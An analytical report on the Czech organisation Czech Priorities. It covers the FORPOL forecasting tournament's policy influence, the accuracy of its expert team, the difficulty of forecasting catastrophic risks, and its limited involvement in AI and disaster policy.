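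According to Czech Priorities, its forecasts informed a redesign of debt relief that was under way amid strong lobbying and with too few staff. In June 2023, three months after the tournament ended, the government approved a three-year debt relief period for all debtors, according to a press release from Ústav státu a práva AV ČR (2023), the law institute of the Czech Academy of Sciences. The institute complained that the change ignored differences in what individual debtors could afford. An amendment to the insolvency act passed in 2024, and guidance from the Czech Ministry of Justice (2024) explains how the amendment regulates the assessment of what a debtor could earn.

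None of this links the forecasts to a particular provision. The guidance came from the justice ministry, whereas the forecasters had worked on debt for the labour ministry, and the government had its own economists arguing for debt relief. The forecasts may well have helped overstretched officials argue their case or plan their work. A stronger claim would require a document showing that an official used one of the probabilities to choose between options.

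The other use that Czech Priorities names was in Slovakia, where the finance ministry asked for the probabilities of outlying scenarios for the European economy to check against its own judgement. A finance ministry usually has a central forecast of growth but finds it harder to say how likely a very bad year is. If its staff have been treating a deep recession as a 2 per cent risk and outside forecasters say 10 per cent, they have a reason to re-examine their assumptions. The ministry requested the forecasts with a specific use in mind, as the scoping lessons recommend.

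Other partners told the organisers that they had used the forecasts in longer policy cycles, but Czech Priorities wrote in September 2023 that it had not yet seen evidence of this. It also warned other teams not to expect large measurable effects, because large decisions draw on many inputs and much negotiation, while the uses that can be traced are usually small. That is probably right, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to distinguish a project with large untraceable effects from one with only small effects.

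### Were the forecasts accurate?

Czech Priorities gave no accuracy score for FORPOL in either of its two reports on the tournament. Many of the questions could not yet have been scored. The nearest substitute is the later record of Czech Priorities' expert forecasting team, which publishes questions on Metaculus. The team's page there, *Odborný Predikční Tým* ("expert forecasting team"), listed 72 questions in November 2026. Seven of the questions displayed had known numerical answers.

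| Question | Group forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women elected to Czech municipal councils, 2026 | 17,800 | 17,810 | under 1% |
| Average Czech monthly wage, first half of 2026 (crowns) | 50,900 | 50,647 | under 1% |
| People aged 17 or under prosecuted for violent crime, 2025 | 1,211 | 1,303 | 7% too low |
| Members of the Czech Scout and Sokol organisations, 2023 | 216,000 | 235,352 | 8% too low |
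| Seats for the winning party in the US House, 2026 | 230 | 254 | 9% too low |
| Cybercrimes registered by Czech police, 2025 | 18,800 | 21,137 | 11% too low |
| Suicides among people aged 19 or under, 2025 | 52 | 65 | 20% too low |

Most of these forecasts are close enough to help someone drawing up a budget. The five largest errors are all underestimates, which would happen by chance about one time in 32. The group may therefore tend to underestimate change, but there are too few questions to be confident. The comparison also leaves out how uncertain the forecasters were. Whether 52 suicides was a reasonable forecast depends on how likely the group thought 65 was. Some of the forecasts may date from late in the period, when part of the data was already public.

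We can learn even less from the yes-or-no questions. In Metaculus' *Will at least one of the agencies Moody's, Fitch or S&P lower* (2024), 17 forecasters put the chance of a cut in the Czech credit rating by the end of 2025 at 5 per cent. No cut came, so the forecast earned an excellent Brier score of 0.0025. The team also considered a killing with more than five victims, a demonstration of more than 100,000 people and a major epidemic, none of which happened. Someone who knew nothing about the country would have scored just as well on all of these questions by answering 5 per cent to every alarming one.

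### A standing team

By March 2023 Czech Priorities had decided to separate its search for talent from its work for officials, which it planned to give to a standing team like the one it had formed after OPTIONS. It was talking to more than 30 forecasters individually. It had not yet decided whether the team should specialise by topic or whether the team's work should be public. It was also looking for customers outside government who might want rapid predictions.

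The team was still working in late 2026. On one of its open questions, Metaculus' *Will the so-called Czech ammunition initiative be politically abolished*, 15 forecasters gave a 26 per cent chance that the Czech-led scheme to buy shells for Ukraine would end or pass to another country by the end of the year. But the group answering each question is often small. Several questions about 2025 drew 18 to 20 people, while many of the newer ones drew between four and eleven. The questions now also cover the football World Cup, a possible stock-market listing for the grocery company Rohlík and the valuation of the AI company ElevenLabs. This wider range suits a team with customers outside government. It is less clear how often ministries ask the team for forecasts, which was its original purpose.

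Software can now do much of the work that FORPOL struggled to find volunteers for. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) had AI agents research and forecast 1,417 questions about events that had already taken place. The agents worked offline from a fixed collection of 15 million documents, so the researchers could score them immediately. The test is large enough to detect a difference of 0.004 in Brier score between two agents. With FORPOL's 54 questions and the same amount of noise, the smallest detectable difference would be about 0.02. The benchmark only compares agents with each other, so it doesn't show whether they would beat a Czech crowd on an obscure indicator of household debt, but a ministry could easily test this by giving both the same questions. Agents would also keep forecasting after three weeks, when volunteers lost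 interest. They would help less with the three quarters of promising leads that came to nothing, because those depended on officials having the time and a reason to use a forecast.

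## Catastrophic risk, AI and influence in Czechia and the EU since 2023

Czech Priorities' standing team mostly answers questions about things that happen every year, such as wages, crime and elections. Global catastrophes are much harder to forecast, and the organisation seems to have published little about them.

### What counts as a global catastrophe

Writers disagree about how much worldwide harm makes a risk globally catastrophic. Some set the threshold at 10 million deaths, others at a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million. COVID-19 passed the first threshold on most estimates of excess deaths, though not on the official count of confirmed deaths, and fell far short of the second. Two forecasters who agree about the future could therefore give very different probabilities of a "global catastrophe" by 2050.

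In *Existují reálně globální katastrofická biologická rizika?*, Macela and Boštíková (2025), researchers at the Czech University of Defence, use a higher threshold for biological risks. They write about risks that could destroy humanity as a species, while acknowledging that there is no agreed exact definition yet. They also point out that states and armies treat biological defence as routine but somewhat neglect these extreme risks. This matters for Czech Priorities, which works by asking officials what they need to know, because officials are unlikely to bring up a risk that no office deals with.

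### Why such risks are hard to forecast

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent every year, the chance of 80 years without one would be 0.99 to the power of 80, or about 45 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year, it would be about 92 per cent. Eighty years without nuclear war therefore favour the lower figure by only about two to one. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about 67 per cent. Yet over the next hundred years, the lower figure implies roughly a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war, and the higher one 63 per cent.

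The calculation also assumes that the yearly risk never changes, which is doubtful because the number of weapons and the states that own them change. For advanced AI there isn't even such a record, because the systems that worry people most are so new. Nobody could look back on a history that included human extinction, so our survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

Scoring does little to separate good from bad forecasts of rare disasters. Suppose a tournament has questions on several unrelated disasters, each with a true probability of 1 per cent. Eva always answers 1 per cent and Tomáš always answers 0.1 per cent. Tomáš gets a slightly better Brier score whenever a disaster doesn't happen, so on a single question he beats Eva 99 times out of 100. He still wins 79 per cent of the time over 24 questions, the number in the OPTIONS tournament, and 37 per cent of the time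 over 100. A scoring rule with heavier penalties would hurt him more if a disaster happened, but he would still beat Eva if none did.

Many of the important questions will also have no answer for decades, so organisers can't use them to award prizes. If the question is about human extinction, a forecaster who cares only about the prize should put the probability at zero, because nobody would be alive to receive a prize for correctly predicting it.

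One way around this is to split a distant risk into steps. In an invented example, forecasters put the chance of a direct war between Russia and NATO in the next ten years at 5 per cent, the chance that such a war would turn nuclear at 10 per cent, and the chance that it would then become a global catastrophe at 20 per cent. Multiplying these gives an overall risk of 0.1 per cent. Events in the next few years will provide some evidence about the first number, but probably not about the other two. The errors also multiply. If each true figure is twice the forecast, the overall risk is 0.8 per cent, eight times as high.

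Errors of this size could change a government's priorities. If a catastrophe that would kill one in ten of Czechia's ten million people has a yearly probability of 0.1 per cent, deaths would average 1,000 a year, about twice as many as from Czech road accidents. If the probability is 0.01 per cent, the average is 100 and road safety looks more urgent. The historical record often can't settle a tenfold disagreement like this. A national ranking like the one Czech Priorities first planned would have had to rely on judgement here, and economists would also have needed to estimate how much each measure reduced the risk.

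### What Czech Priorities has done on extreme risks

Czech Priorities does not appear to have published a dedicated study of pandemics, nuclear war or AI as catastrophic risks. These subjects are mostly minor topics in its public work, though some of its advice to officials may never have become public.

Czech Priorities' thesis programme for 2020 and 2021 had five research areas: the use of science in policymaking, measuring social progress, methods of evaluating policy, the effects of existing policies and budgets, and socioeconomic priorities. None was about catastrophic risk or AI, although students could propose other topics they thought important enough. The organisation named the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford as one of its inspirations and linked to the institute's research agenda, a large part of which dealt with the very long-term future and the risk of human extinction.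 It presumably knew this literature but preferred to steer students towards questions more relevant to Czech budgets.

The 2021 megatrends study came somewhat closer to addressing catastrophic risk, since it covered automation and infrastructure failure. But a list of megatrends is a poor tool for finding catastrophic risks, because trends are already under way, while a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic may give little warning. A single rating of importance also mixes probability with severity. An expert who rates a challenge 6 out of 10 may mean that it is certain and moderately harmful or that it is unlikely but disastrous, and these call for different preparations.

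FORPOL had one topic on a pandemic, in which the health ministry asked about tests, vaccinations and hospital admissions as COVID-19 faded. The answers were useful for planning, but the forecasters had nearly three years of Czech data on the disease, and predicting the next pandemic would have been a very different task. None of the 15 topics Czech Priorities listed in March 2023 covered nuclear war or the dangers of AI. The standing team later asked about a major epidemic, but it rarely takes on such questions.

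There are reasonable explanations for this. FORPOL began with the needs of particular offices, and most offices have more immediate problems than a possible catastrophe. In 2018, Kleňha had also been reluctant to compete for money that might otherwise go to AI safety. Other people in Prague were already working on AI safety. The Czech Association for Effective Altruism, which Kleňha once led, describes several AI safety projects of its own, which should not be credited to Czech Priorities.

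### A vision for the country

During the presidential campaign, Czech Priorities talked to Petr Pavel, a retired general and former chair of NATO's Military Committee, about using foresight in public policy. Pavel won the election in January 2023. Two months later, Czech Priorities wrote that he was still interested in using foresight with broad participation to predict national risks and opportunities.

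After a year and a half of preparation, the team said it was starting work with the new president, Petr Pavel, and his office on a nationwide process to agree on a long-lasting vision for the Czech Republic. It cited Estonia, which had made digital public services a national project, as an example of success, and it also drew on long-term visions from Latvia and Spain. The team thought that consensus on a stable, ambitious and achievable vision would be very valuable for Czech democracy and well-being. It saw Pavel as a good person to lead the discussion and then promote the result because he belonged to no party.

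A Czech president can bring people together but does not run ministries or write the budget, so governments would have had to carry out the vision. A vision for 2050 would also have had to survive about seven parliamentary elections. Pavel had just defeated Andrej Babiš, the leader of the largest opposition party, and Babiš's voters might not have seen Pavel as neutral. Wide agreement is easiest to reach on a vision that sets few priorities, because almost everyone wants a safe and prosperous country. But ministries can act on a vision only if it puts one aim, such as digital services, ahead of another.

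The team put the chance of raising enough money in the following months at 86 per cent. It planned to raise the money from individual philanthropists, none of whom would give more than 5 per cent of the budget. That meant at least 20 donors, which would have made it harder to dismiss the vision as one rich person's project. The forecast was less exact than a good tournament question, since people could disagree about what counted as "enough" and when the months were up. The forecasters also needed the money themselves, so they had reason to sound confident. Their Brier score was about 0.02 if they raised it and 0.74 if they did not. Czech Priorities does not seem to have announced the result.

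It is also unclear how far the process got. The president's office reported after his first hundred days that it had held a round table with representatives of Generation Z (Kancelář prezidenta republiky, 2023), but this was much narrower and meant to help the office communicate with young people. EUROPEUM's *The Czech Republic in 2050*, which runs until December 2027, seems closer to the original plan but is another institute's project. It aims to involve people of different generations in a debate about the country's future, starting from its pro-Western orientation and its membership of the EU and NATO.

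### European networks

By March 2023 Czech Priorities had joined a network of foresight practitioners run by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Through this network, Czech Priorities ran a calibration workshop for the EU Competence Centre on Participatory and Deliberative Democracy, which helps public bodies involve citizens in decisions.

In a typical workshop of this kind, people answer factual questions and say how sure they are of each answer. Someone who claims to be 90 per cent sure of 20 answers and gets only 14 right learns that they are overconfident. This is useful training for officials who have never worked with probabilities, but much less useful for estimating catastrophic risks, because people would need to answer hundreds of questions before they could tell whether their "1 per cent" should have been 0.1 per cent.

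Czech Priorities presented itself as a foresight organisation because most of its partners already believed that government should think harder about the future, but did not understand forecasting. Offering foresight gave the team access to them, and it could then suggest a forecast where one suited the problem. The team suspected that this approach worked especially well in the EU, where "foresight" had become a buzzword. Most of its reputation in foresight had come from the megatrends study.

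Joining a network and running a workshop are modest achievements. They show that people outside Czechia took an interest in Czech Priorities' methods, but not that it influenced European policy on AI or disaster preparedness.

### AI and disaster policy at home

If Czech Priorities has influenced Czech AI policy, it has most likely done so through the Ministry of Industry and Trade. The ministry was one of FORPOL's partners, and Kučera and colleagues used the megatrends study in their 2024 analysis for it. The ministry also coordinates the national AI strategy, *Národní strategie umělé inteligence ČR 2030*, which begins with AI in research and innovation and sets goals for infrastructure, excellent scientists and good conditions for research. The ministry might well have wanted Czech Priorities' advice on these subjects, but it is unclear whether it asked for any. The megatrends study would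 have been of limited help anyway, because AI had changed so much since 2021.

Czech Priorities had weaker links to disaster planning. The interior ministry's fire and rescue service leads Czech civil protection, but Czech Priorities named neither the service nor the ministry as a partner in FORPOL. *Peer Review Report Czechia 2026* (Gheorghiță, Małachowski and Sacadura, 2026) assessed the country's disaster risk management under an EU programme. Such reviews could give forecasters a chance to contribute, since a country has to judge how likely different disasters are before deciding which to prepare for.

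Newer groups ran the public campaign about AI risk in Prague. Sedlák reported in *Musíme omezit nové algoritmy, výrobu čipů a regulovat výpočetní výkon* on two non-profits that had recently formed there, one of which held a demonstration on 31 August 2026. The student organisers had hoped for at least 500 people, but Sedlák estimated the crowd at a few dozen at most, up from eight at an earlier event. After the speeches, the demonstrators set off for the Office of the Government.

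Sedlák thought the demonstration had almost no chance of achieving its aims, partly because the speeches were poor and partly because Czechs worry more about housing and the cost of living. Czech Priorities had usually approached officials directly, which does not require a large turnout. But this approach also depended on someone in government caring about the question, and low public interest gives politicians little reason to ask about AI risk.

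### The organisation today

The standing forecasting team is the clearest public sign that Czech Priorities remains active. In 2023 the organisation reported that it had published forecasts in the weekly *Respekt* and was working with the private school network SCIO on tournaments for pupils. That September it claimed that the tournament and its media appearances had strengthened its position as one of the leading Czech institutions in foresight.

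Kleňha was still evaluating Czech Priorities' work in 2025, but it is unclear whether he remains in charge or where the organisation's money now comes from.
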